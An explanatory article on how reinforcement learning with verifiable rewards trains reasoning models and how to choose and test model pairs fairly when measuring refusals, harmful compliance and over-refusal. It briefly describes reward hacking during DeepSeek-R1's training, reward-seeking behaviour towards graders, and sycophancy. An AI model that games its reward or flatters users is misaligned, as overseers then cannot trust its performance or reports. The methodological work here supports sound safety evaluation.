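# Comparing chat models with reasoning models: does training on checkable answers change alignment?

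## Chat models, reasoning models and how each is trained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Assistants built on these networks are broadly either chat models, which follow instructions and answer directly, or reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, called a thinking trace, before giving a final answer. Developers train models to reason this way largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and reward the answers that pass.

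Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has made models much better at mathematics and programming. Its effect on their alignment, which here means how a model refuses requests, what it values and whom it tries to please, is less clear. A chat model has usually learned to refuse dangerous requests and keep a certain tone, but the programs that check answers during RLVR test neither habit. These habits may survive the extra training or weaken. It is hard to tell which by comparing a released reasoning model with a released chat model, because the two rarely differ by only one stage of training.

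### How developers make a chat model

Everything starts with pretraining. The developer takes a corpus of one to twenty trillion tokens, by the figures in Krishnamurthy's *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), and adjusts the network's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

Each term is small when the network gave a high probability to the actual next token. This training produces a base model, which continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the largest Llama 3.1 base model, made by Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Nothing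 in the loss rewards stopping, helping or declining. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) makes the general point that this objective favours probable text over true or safe text, so making a base model bigger does not by itself align it.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example texts, typically requests paired with good answers. After that comes training on human preferences. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request, and the developer fits a reward model r to their choices, often with the Bradley-Terry formula:

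P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to give answers with a high r. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

According to Lambert, SFT teaches format and lays the base for following instructions, while preference training mostly affects style. A model can learn to refuse at either stage, from example answers that decline a request or from comparisons in which a refusal is preferred. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open training recipe, reports the scores of a 405-billion-parameter model after each stage. Its average over six safety tests was already 87.7 after SFT and fell to 85.5 after DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers against those of a reference model,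 rose from 30.4% to 49.8% with DPO. In that recipe, the refusals seem to have come from the SFT examples and much of the style from the preference training.

### Rewarding what a program can check

The name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) also comes from *Tülu 3*. The method replaces the reward model used in preference training with a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer; for code, it runs the submission against test cases. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts this with preference training, where the target is a matter of taste. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided learned reward models for reasoning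 tasks because a model under long training tends to find and exploit flaws in the reward model.

Formally, the training looks for a model π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(q, o) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where q is a question, o an output that the model writes for it, and r(q, o) the checker's verdict. KL divergence measures how far one model's probabilities over outputs have moved from another's. The reference model π_ref is in the simplest case the starting model, the exact model from which the run began, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

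A common way to climb this objective is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to one question, 64 in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The checker marks each. Every answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

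Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. The cycle then repeats with new questions. If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rarer. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer.

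The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network of about the same size that estimates how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without that network because the group average serves instead. It keeps PPO's safeguard against overlarge updates. With ρ for the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, the quantity to maximise is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

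so a rewarded answer earns nothing further once its probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε.

Rewards of this kind depend only on the final answer. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so a false step in the thinking trace gets as much credit as the sound steps if the final answer is right. An output that says "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

### What went into DeepSeek-R1

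R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, is about as close as a large model has come to training with RLVR alone. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no SFT, and trained it for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. The reward gave equal weight to correct answers and to a prescribed format that separates reasoning from answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The outputs also grew much longer, though the reward did not include length. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, its outputs were hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

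DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of worked examples, which were correct solutions from R1-Zero that annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, had rewritten in a conversational first person. The second stage was RLVR, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In the third, the team sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers, translation and similar tasks, some of them from V3's SFT data. It then fine-tuned the original V3-Base on this combined set, so R1 was trained on text from the RLVR model but did not start from its weights.

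The fourth stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable problems. For the final 400 steps, the team added general requests and used two reward models to score the answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the thinking trace as well as the answer. The team kept this part short because longer training on the helpfulness reward led to reward hacking, with the reward rising while performance on competitive programming fell.

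Guo and colleagues published scores for each intermediate model, which show roughly what each training stage did. IF-Eval measures whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions.

| Model | Training that produced it | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on the base model | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
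| R1 Dev2 | RLVR on Dev1 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 with checkable, helpfulness and safety rewards | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

Training from Dev1 to Dev2 was almost entirely RLVR, and the mathematics score rose by 15 points while IF-Eval rose by 0.3. AlpacaEval rose by more than 25 points from Dev3 to R1, when preference rewards were added, and mathematics rose by less than two. On these measures, RLVR alone changed the model's manner rather little, but none of the three scores measures refusal.

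The DeepSeek team also used the 800,000 examples to distill R1's abilities into six smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Distillation is SFT of one model on text written by a stronger one, in this case R1's reasoning. The team did no reinforcement learning on the smaller models. They count as reasoning models by any ordinary definition, since they write long thinking traces before they answer, but they were never trained with rewards from a checker. Five of the six started from base models, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, started from a finished chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

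### From o1 to adjustable effort

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and a description of the training, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called it "quite influential" among people who do reinforcement learning on language models. Hybrid models, which let the user switch thinking on and off, appeared the same year; early ones included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3. By 2026, the flagship models had adjustable thinking effort. This is convenient for users but makes it harder to compare chat models with reasoning models, because a developer who ships one model with an effort setting has no reason to ship a matching chat model.

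### The behaviours at issue

Refusal is the easiest to count, and it takes two rates to describe it:

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests carried out / harmful requests made

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / harmless requests made

Many papers call the harmful compliance rate the attack success rate. A model that refuses everything has a perfect 0% on it but an over-refusal rate of 100%. Measuring both rates also helps show why a model's behavior changed. If training simply makes the model more willing to answer, harmful compliance rises and over-refusal falls. Both can rise if the model gets worse at telling harmful requests, such as one for a bomb recipe, from harmless ones, such as a question about killing a stuck computer process.

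In DeepSeek's own safety report, R1 scored worse than V3, by a margin that depended on which requests were tested. On an in-house set of 1,120 risky questions, without the external filter that the company runs on its service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% and V3 to 17.6%. R1 refused 5.6% and V3 8.1%, but these rates don't measure over-refusal because the questions were all risky. The gap was wider on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where R1 had a safety score of 35.0 and V3 67.0. Guo and colleagues attribute R1's poor result to requests that touch on copyright, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", so a reader concerned about weapons would need a different measure. None of these figures isolates the effect of RLVR, because many stages separate R1 from V3.

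Values are harder to measure, so researchers mostly infer them from a model's judgements on moral dilemmas and its choices in games where it can cooperate or act in its own interest. Honesty towards users covers admitting ignorance, stating confidence that matches accuracy, and not agreeing with people just to please them. Agreeing to please is called sycophancy, and Krishnamurthy treats it as a known by-product of preference training, so the chat model may be the one that starts with this problem. Honesty towards graders means solving the task as intended even when an easier trick would also pass the check. A model that changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards is called reward-seeking, and RLVR is an obvious possible cause.

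### What one should expect RLVR to do

There are decent reasons to expect this training to leave these behaviours unchanged. The training questions cover mathematics and code and include no harmful requests, so no update directly lowers the probability of refusing one. The model also learns from its own outputs, so the updates adjust the probabilities of things it already writes, whereas SFT on somebody else's text can pull it towards things it would never have written. Finally, Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the KL penalty as a way to keep the trained model near the supervised one, so that it does not drift into gibberish that scores well. The penalty should also keep the model's refusals close to those of the supervised model.

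*Tülu 3* used RLVR as its last training stage, after SFT and DPO. This stage raised the 405-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 59.9 to 67.3, while its safety average went from 85.5 to 86.7. The result is encouraging, but Tülu 3 received only a small amount of RLVR and remained a chat model, whereas R1-Zero was trained for ten thousand steps.

The argument that the KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point looks weaker on inspection. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* set it at 0.001. In *DeepSeek-R1* the penalty for a single output is u − log u − 1, where u is the output's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained one. If an answer becomes a thousand times as probable as it was under the reference, u is 0.001 and the penalty is about 5.9. Multiplied by β, that subtracts about 0.006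 from an objective in which advantages are of the order of 1. The DeepSeek team also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, because a long run has to move the model far from its starting point. The penalty therefore ties the model to a recent version of itself and only loosely to the starting model. Clipping was also a weak constraint, since ε was 10 in R1's first reinforcement stage, which lets a rewarded answer become eleven times as probable before the clip applies. Other projects have dropped the penalty entirely, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), in training models to do mathematics with tools. A given RLVR run may still stay close to the starting model, but one has to measure the distance to know.

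The reward also gives a direct reason to expect erosion. In the worked case above, an answer that declined to commit would have had an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer, while a lucky guess would have had +1.73. Over thousands of steps, this teaches a model to attempt every problem. The habit could spread to attempting every request, since the same weights produce both behaviors, but whether it does is an empirical question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss of abstention among the side effects of reasoning training, along with weaker instruction-following in long outputs and thinking traces that can leak private or harmful material.

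On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. On the questions both models attempted, R1 was more accurate (34.6% against 27.5%), and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better. So the change was partly an improvement, although R1's accuracy was modest on the questions that it attempted and V3 did not.

Tu and colleagues do not think these costs are specific to RLVR, and their own table supports this. On another set of questions, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while the version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 left 76, a drop of 97%. Accuracy on shared questions was almost unchanged at about 17.5%. The distilled model was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. This is not quite a before-and-after comparison, though, because the distilled model started from the Qwen base model and never went through the chat training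 in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may have learned to abstain.

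## Choosing which two models to compare

Studies of reasoning models often use a chat model in place of the true starting model, as in the comparison of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the model distilled from R1. This substitution can change the conclusion. In the same table, Tu and colleagues also report results for RL-Reasoning-32B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, which left 63 questions unanswered. Compared with the chat model, which left 2,492 unanswered, reinforcement learning seems to have nearly eliminated abstention, but compared with the distilled model, which left 76, it seems to have had almost no effect. The right interpretation depends on which model the reinforcement learning started from, and that can't be determined from the name RL-Reasoning-32B.

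### Three questions that look like one

The question "Are reasoning models less safe than chat models?" can mean three different things, and each requires comparing a different pair of models.

The training question is what the run did to the weights. A developer needs the answer before deciding whether to mix safety data into an RLVR run. The test compares the model at the start of the run with the model at the end, using the same prompt and manner of answering so that only the weights differ.

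The thinking question is how a thinking trace affects a model's answers. It matters to anyone who has to choose whether to turn a model's thinking on or off. The comparison uses one model with fixed weights, which answers the same requests once with a trace and once without.

The product question is how two finished systems differ. For example, a hospital choosing between two services wants to know which one gives dangerous advice more often. It doesn't need to know whether the cause is RLVR, older training data or a filter in front of the model. It can therefore compare any two products, as long as it tests them the way its staff would use them.

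People can easily mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about another. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on conversations about grief, loneliness and similar troubles, including on whether the models held back advice when appropriate. An early comparison across models suggested that reasoning hurts this restraint. They withdrew that interpretation after switching thinking on and off within 11 models and finding no significant decrease in any of them. The pooled change was +0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57), with each behaviour scored from 1 to 10.

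They were right to withdraw it, but they also list "reasoning-mode tuning" among the things that do not affect restraint. Switching thinking on and off cannot show that, because both settings use the same trained weights. If the training had made all 11 models more likely to give advice in both settings, the test would have given the same result.

### Four conditions instead of two

The usual comparison sets a chat model that answers directly against a reasoning model that thinks first. Two things change at once, so the result mixes the training question with the thinking question. The remedy is to test two more conditions: the chat model with an instruction to think before answering, and the reasoning model with its thinking off. Here is an invented example, with harmful compliance rates for all four:

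| | Answers directly | Thinks first |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 10% | 12% |
| Reasoning model | 16% | 24% |

The usual comparison would show a 14-point gap in harmful compliance, from 10% to 24%. There are two ways to split that gap between the weights and thinking. If the weights change first, harmful compliance goes from 10% to 16%, and turning thinking on takes it to 24%, so the weights account for 6 points and thinking for 8. If thinking is turned on first, in the chat model, the rate goes from 10% to 12%, and changing the weights takes it to 24%, so thinking accounts for 2 points and the weights for 12.

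Neither split is a mistake. They disagree because thinking adds 2 points in the chat model and 8 in the reasoning model. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = (24 − 16) − (12 − 10) = 6 points

These 6 points appear only when the new weights and the thinking are combined. They might arise if training changed what the model writes in its trace, leading it to comply with requests it would have refused without thinking. Averaging the two orders gives 9 points to the weights and 5 to thinking, but neither average describes a model that anyone could run. It is better to publish all four rates and use the difference that fits the decision. The 12-point difference is relevant to someone who will always run the reasoning model with thinking on and would have had the chat model think too. For someone who hopes to make the reasoning model safe by turning thinking off, the relevant fact is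 that its compliance rate would still be 6 points higher than the chat model's.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In the invented example, thinking multiplies harmful compliance by 1.2 in the chat model and by 1.5 in the reasoning model, so there is an interaction whether we compare ratios or differences. If the reasoning model's rate with thinking had been 19.2%, thinking would have multiplied the rate by 1.2 in both models. There would then have been no interaction on the ratio scale, but still one of 1.2 percentage points on the difference scale. A study that reports an interaction should therefore state the scale.

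Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, come close to the full design. They tested two reasoning models that other groups had made by fine-tuning the same chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on written-out reasoning. To turn thinking off, they closed the thinking trace before the model had written anything in it. These are the shares of requests refused on StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o:

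| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.0% | no figure |
| OpenThinker-32B | 88.5% | 46.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 64.8% | 49.4% |

In the usual comparison, refusals fall by similar amounts in the two reasoning models, 49 points in OpenThinker and 46 in s1.1. But turning thinking off brings back most of the refusals OpenThinker lost and only about a third of those s1.1 lost. When the weights are changed first and thinking is added second, the weights account for 6 points of OpenThinker's drop and thinking for 43. For s1.1, the weights account for 30 points and thinking for 15.

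Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's refusal rate when told to think first is missing, so the effects can't be calculated in the other order, with thinking first and the weights second. If the model still refused 95% of the requests, that order would attribute all 49 of OpenThinker's points to the weights. Closing the trace may also do more than remove the thinking. OpenThinker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58 to 44 in that condition, so its training had probably not prepared it to answer this way.

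The missing condition is easy to add because it needs only an extra instruction. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used it as the baseline, comparing six pairs, each with a chat model told to reason first and a reasoning model. The match is imperfect because a chat model asked to think usually writes a short plan, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of trial and error.

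### The kinds of pair on offer

Few researchers get to choose freely. They take the models that developers have released, which come in five kinds of pair.

| Pair | Example | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One model before and after a training run | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR | Only the run |
| Siblings trained separately from one base model | Olmo 3 Instruct and Think; the 2025 Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking releases | SFT examples, preference data, length and order of training |
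| A distilled model and a chat model of its size | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | The teacher's habits; often chat training that only one of them had |
| A hybrid model with thinking on and off | Qwen3-32B | The thinking trace; the weights are the same |
| Products of different companies | An OpenAI reasoning model and an Anthropic chat model | Nearly everything, including size, pretraining and policy on refusals |

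Only a comparison of the same model before and after training on checkable answers (RLVR) directly shows what that training changes, and the result holds only for that starting model. Tülu 3 before and after its final RLVR stage is one such pair, with a finished chat model at the start. DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero are another, but they can't show whether RLVR erodes refusals, because a base model has had no chat training to teach it to refuse. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) notes that when a run starts from a base model, some of the improvement on reasoning tests may come from better instruction-following. A change in harmful compliance would be ambiguous in the same way, since a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better.

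The main problem with this kind of pair is that it is hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues found it hard to measure what large-scale reinforcement learning had done to R1 and to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, because the developers had not released intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Their list of starting models gives none for QwQ-32B.

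Two models trained from the same base are siblings. They share their pretraining, which removes much of the variation between them, but their later training still differs. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are siblings whose later training also overlaps, since R1's fine-tuning examples included some of V3's.

Comparing sibling models can show that their performance differs without showing why. On *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, most reasoning models did better than their chat siblings, but those in Mistral's Ministral family did worse on almost every dataset. The researchers considered forgetting, overfitting, mismatched training data, too little training and a fault in the verifiable rewards as explanations, but had no way to decide among them.

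Published checkpoints can help narrow down which training stage made two models differ. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how reasoning and chat models choose between risky options, following Olmo 3 7B Think and Instruct through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Neither DPO nor RLVR had a systematic effect, so the researchers hypothesize that the two models diverged mainly at the first SFT stage. Choices between gambles are very different from refusals, but if refusals behave similarly, comparing only the final Think and Instruct models would lead us to attribute to RLVR a difference that SFT caused.

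Researchers should also check that the two models were trained from the same base model. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) uses a pair from Olmo 3.1 and a pair from Qwen3, and describes each pair as sharing a base model. But the Qwen3 models it names are a thinking model with 80 billion parameters and an instruct model with 30 billion. Two models of those sizes cannot have started from the same weights, so either a name is wrong or the pair does not share a base model.

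Distilled models are often compared with chat models of the same size because their names look matched. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the matched baseline for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, although the distilled model was not trained from it. The same chat model is also the baseline for QwQ-32B, so two of the study's six comparisons share it. The paper discloses this and counts five distinct baselines, but any oddity in that chat model still affects two comparisons.

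"Matched" often means only that two networks have the same shape. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) assembles six sets of models, each with a base, a chat and a reasoning model. It replaces layers of the chat model with the corresponding layers of the reasoning model, which requires the two to have the same shape. But the reasoning models were trained in different ways. The Qwen and Llama ones learned from text generated by R1, while the three Ministral ones went through SFT, reinforcement learning and preference optimisation. An average over the six sets would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of any one kind of training.

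The best pair for studying the effect of thinking is a hybrid model with reasoning switched on and off, because the weights are the same in both. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines how often a model's wrong answers coincide. Turning reasoning on made them coincide more often in all ten comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the probability of ten results in that direction would be 1 in 1,024, although comparisons that share models or benchmarks are not fully independent. The study also compared four reasoning models with four others on three benchmarks, for 48 pairings. Four pairings broke the expected order, each time because a Gemma 3 model scored above an Olmo 3 Think model. The effect appears in both designs, but in the second it is mixed with differences between model families.

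Comparing a hybrid model with thinking on and off can't show what the training did, for the same reason that invalidated part of Huang and colleagues' conclusion. Turning thinking off also may not fully stop the reasoning, since some models continue it in the answer.

**Pairs of products from different companies** suit only the product question. If one company's reasoning model refuses less than another company's chat model, the cause may be a difference in the companies' written policies on which requests to refuse.

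### The family tree of DeepScaleR

A small, widely used group of models shows how to find a before-and-after pair and how easy it is to miss one. The facts come from model cards, the pages where developers describe the models they release.

In the model card *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe training a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of R1's distilled models, and used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, so the training changed it a good deal. If the training had changed nothing else, finding that refusals had stayed the same would mean little.

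*DeepSeek-R1* lists the parent of each distilled model, and the parent of the 1.5-billion-parameter version is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The name "R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B" leaves out "Math", which is probably why many readers assume the parent is an ordinary Qwen model. In its model card, Qwen describes Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as a base model meant as a starting point for fine-tuning, advises against using the series for anything except mathematics, and lists the general base model Qwen2.5-1.5B as its parent.

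The whole family looks like this, with each model indented under its parent:

- Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general base model
  - Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general chat model
  - Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model for mathematics
    - Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model for mathematics
    - DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model made by SFT on R1's text
      - DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, after RLVR on mathematics
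      - DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, after RLVR on code

None of the other models in this tree, including DeepScaleR, the distilled model and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, descends from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But it is the obvious choice for anyone who goes by family name and parameter count. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the starting model of both DeepScaleR and the distilled model in a broad audit of reasoning models.

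To see what goes wrong, write each model's name for its harmful compliance rate. The difference between DeepScaleR and the chat model is then a sum over the branches that connect them:

DeepScaleR − Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct =

(DeepScaleR − R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B), the effect of RLVR

\+ (R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B − Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), the effect of distillation

\+ (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B − Qwen2.5-1.5B), the effect of mathematics training

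− (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct − Qwen2.5-1.5B), the effect of chat training

The difference in the last line distorts the comparison most. Suppose that chat training lowered harmful compliance by 30 points and the other three steps had no effect. DeepScaleR would then comply with harmful requests 30 points more often than the chat model. A careless reader would conclude that RLVR had removed its refusals, even though neither DeepScaleR nor the models it was built from ever had that chat training.

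The right comparison for RLVR is DeepScaleR with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, because both write long thinking traces and they differ only in the reinforcement learning. However, the distilled model may refuse few requests to begin with, which would leave little refusal behavior for the training to remove. Even if DeepScaleR refuses as often as the distilled model, the same training might still make a well-aligned chat model refuse less.

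### Checking lineage and settling for the best available pair

Tracing a family tree takes a few minutes for most open models. The steps are these:

1. Find the parent of the reasoning model. On Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, many cards have a field called "base_model". For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it reads "Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B". Despite its name, the field gives the immediate parent, whatever that parent is. DeepScaleR's card lists a distilled reasoning model as its "base model".
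2. Go up the tree, one card at a time, until you reach a model that its developer pretrained from scratch. Do the same for the chat model.
3. Check each link against the developer's paper or the text of the card, and note what kind of training it involved. Compare the parameter counts too, since a mismatch exposes a false pair at once.
4. Find the latest ancestor that the two models share. If the chat model is itself that ancestor, this is a before-and-after comparison. Otherwise, every training stage on either path down from the ancestor is a rival explanation for the result.

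By this test, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the R1 model distilled from it are a good pair for studying distillation, because only one training stage separates them. Four stages separate DeepScaleR from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, three on the DeepScaleR side and one on the Instruct side.

When the ideal pair does not exist, the choice of what to give up should depend on the research question. For studying the effect of thinking, a hybrid model is nearly always available, so there is no reason to compare two sets of weights. The effect of training is harder to study, and the first thing to look for is a saved checkpoint from just before the stage of interest. Olmo 3 has checkpoints for its intermediate stages, and Samway and colleagues found public checkpoints after SFT and after DPO for Tülu 3 70B, two OLMo 2 models and AMD's Instella 3B.

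If a family has no such checkpoint, it is usually better to move to another family than to accept a poor baseline. For example, distillation can be studied on OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which both had chat models as parents, rather than on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which did not. For RLVR, the 1.5-billion family offers two runs from the same parent. One produced DeepScaleR, and Agentica's *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview* describes the other, which used about 24,000 programming problems and a modified form of GRPO. If refusals changed in the same way in both models, the subject of the training problems would probably not be the cause. This would still be weaker evidence than two runs from unrelated models, because both models share their parent's peculiarities.

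When the research concerns one particular reasoning model and only a distant chat relative exists, it helps to use two baselines with different faults. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, these would be Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general assistant that lacks the mathematics training, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Qwen built on the same parent as the reasoning model but recommends only for mathematics. If the reasoning model complies more often than both, the general chat model's lack of mathematics training cannot be the whole explanation. However, both baselines had chat training that the reasoning model missed, and this could still explain the result. It is therefore more accurate to describe the result as a difference between two training recipes, with the stages listed, than as an effect of reasoning training.

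A group with some computing power can also make the missing pair by running RLVR on a chat model of its choice and keeping the weights from before the run. This takes relatively little hardware for small models. For example, the first 1,040 steps of DeepScaleR's training ran on eight A100 GPUs, and the later stages used 32.

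## Equalising prompts, thinking length, grading and statistics

A well-chosen pair of models can still give a false result if the test treats them differently. The settings that cause this are ordinary ones, and Tu and colleagues found that model cards often leave out the exact versions of prompts and datasets needed to repeat a test.

### Chat template and system prompt

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The model learned to refuse inside that pattern. If a researcher leaves out the markers or uses another model's, the request looks more like a document to continue, and the model may continue it instead of refusing. Templates for reasoning models often also include a marker that opens the thinking trace, so a script that omits it can switch off some of the thinking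 without anyone noticing.

Some templates also insert a default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) when the researcher supplies none. In a test with "no system prompt", one model may therefore be told to be a helpful assistant while the other gets no instructions.

For the training question, both models should get exactly the same tokens, which is easy when they share a template. If the run introduced a new format, as R1-Zero's did, both models are worth testing in the old format and the new one, because the training may have changed behaviour only in the format it used. For the product question, each system should keep its own defaults. In either case, someone should print and read the full text that goes into each model. Tu and colleagues report that changes in templates and dataset versions shift mathematics scores by several points, and there is no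 obvious reason why refusal rates would vary less.

The choice of requests can also favour one model. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of a mathematics problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right final answer for 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an old public set, and for none in the newer AIME 2025. It had probably seen many of the old problems in training. Public sets of harmful requests have the same weakness. If one developer used such a set in safety training, its model's refusals on that set are poor evidence of how the model handles new requests. A few hundred newly written requests would be a useful check.

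### Temperature and number of samples

A model gives a probability p to every possible next token, and the sampling temperature T determines how the software draws from them:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

The probabilities are unchanged at T = 1, while at T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Suppose, as a simplification, that the first token decides whether the model refuses, and that refusing has a probability of 60%. The model then refuses 60% of the time at T = 1, 69% at T = 0.5 and always at T = 0.

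A test at T = 0 can therefore exaggerate or hide a change in the model. If training lowers the probability of refusing from 60% to 45%, compliance rises by 15 points at T = 1 but goes from 0% to 100% at T = 0. If training lowers the probability from 95% to 55%, compliance rises by 40 points at T = 1 but stays at 0% at T = 0.

The researcher should sample both models at the same temperature and ideally repeat the test at a second one. Tu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often sharpens a model's output distribution, so a trained model at T = 1 may behave like its starting model at a lower temperature. A difference that appears at only one temperature could come from this sharpening.

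The number of samples matters most when a study counts a request as a failure if any of k answers is harmful. If each answer has an independent chance p of being harmful, then

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one is 2% with one sample, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred. Two identical models would therefore look very different if one had ten attempts and the other had one. Averaging over the answers avoids this problem, because more samples make the average more precise without pushing it up. Counting whether any answer is harmful is still reasonable if the concern is a persistent attacker, who can ask a hundred times, but then both models need the same number of samples.

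### Token limits

If the test stops a reasoning model before it reaches an answer, a grader that looks for harmful answers will find none.

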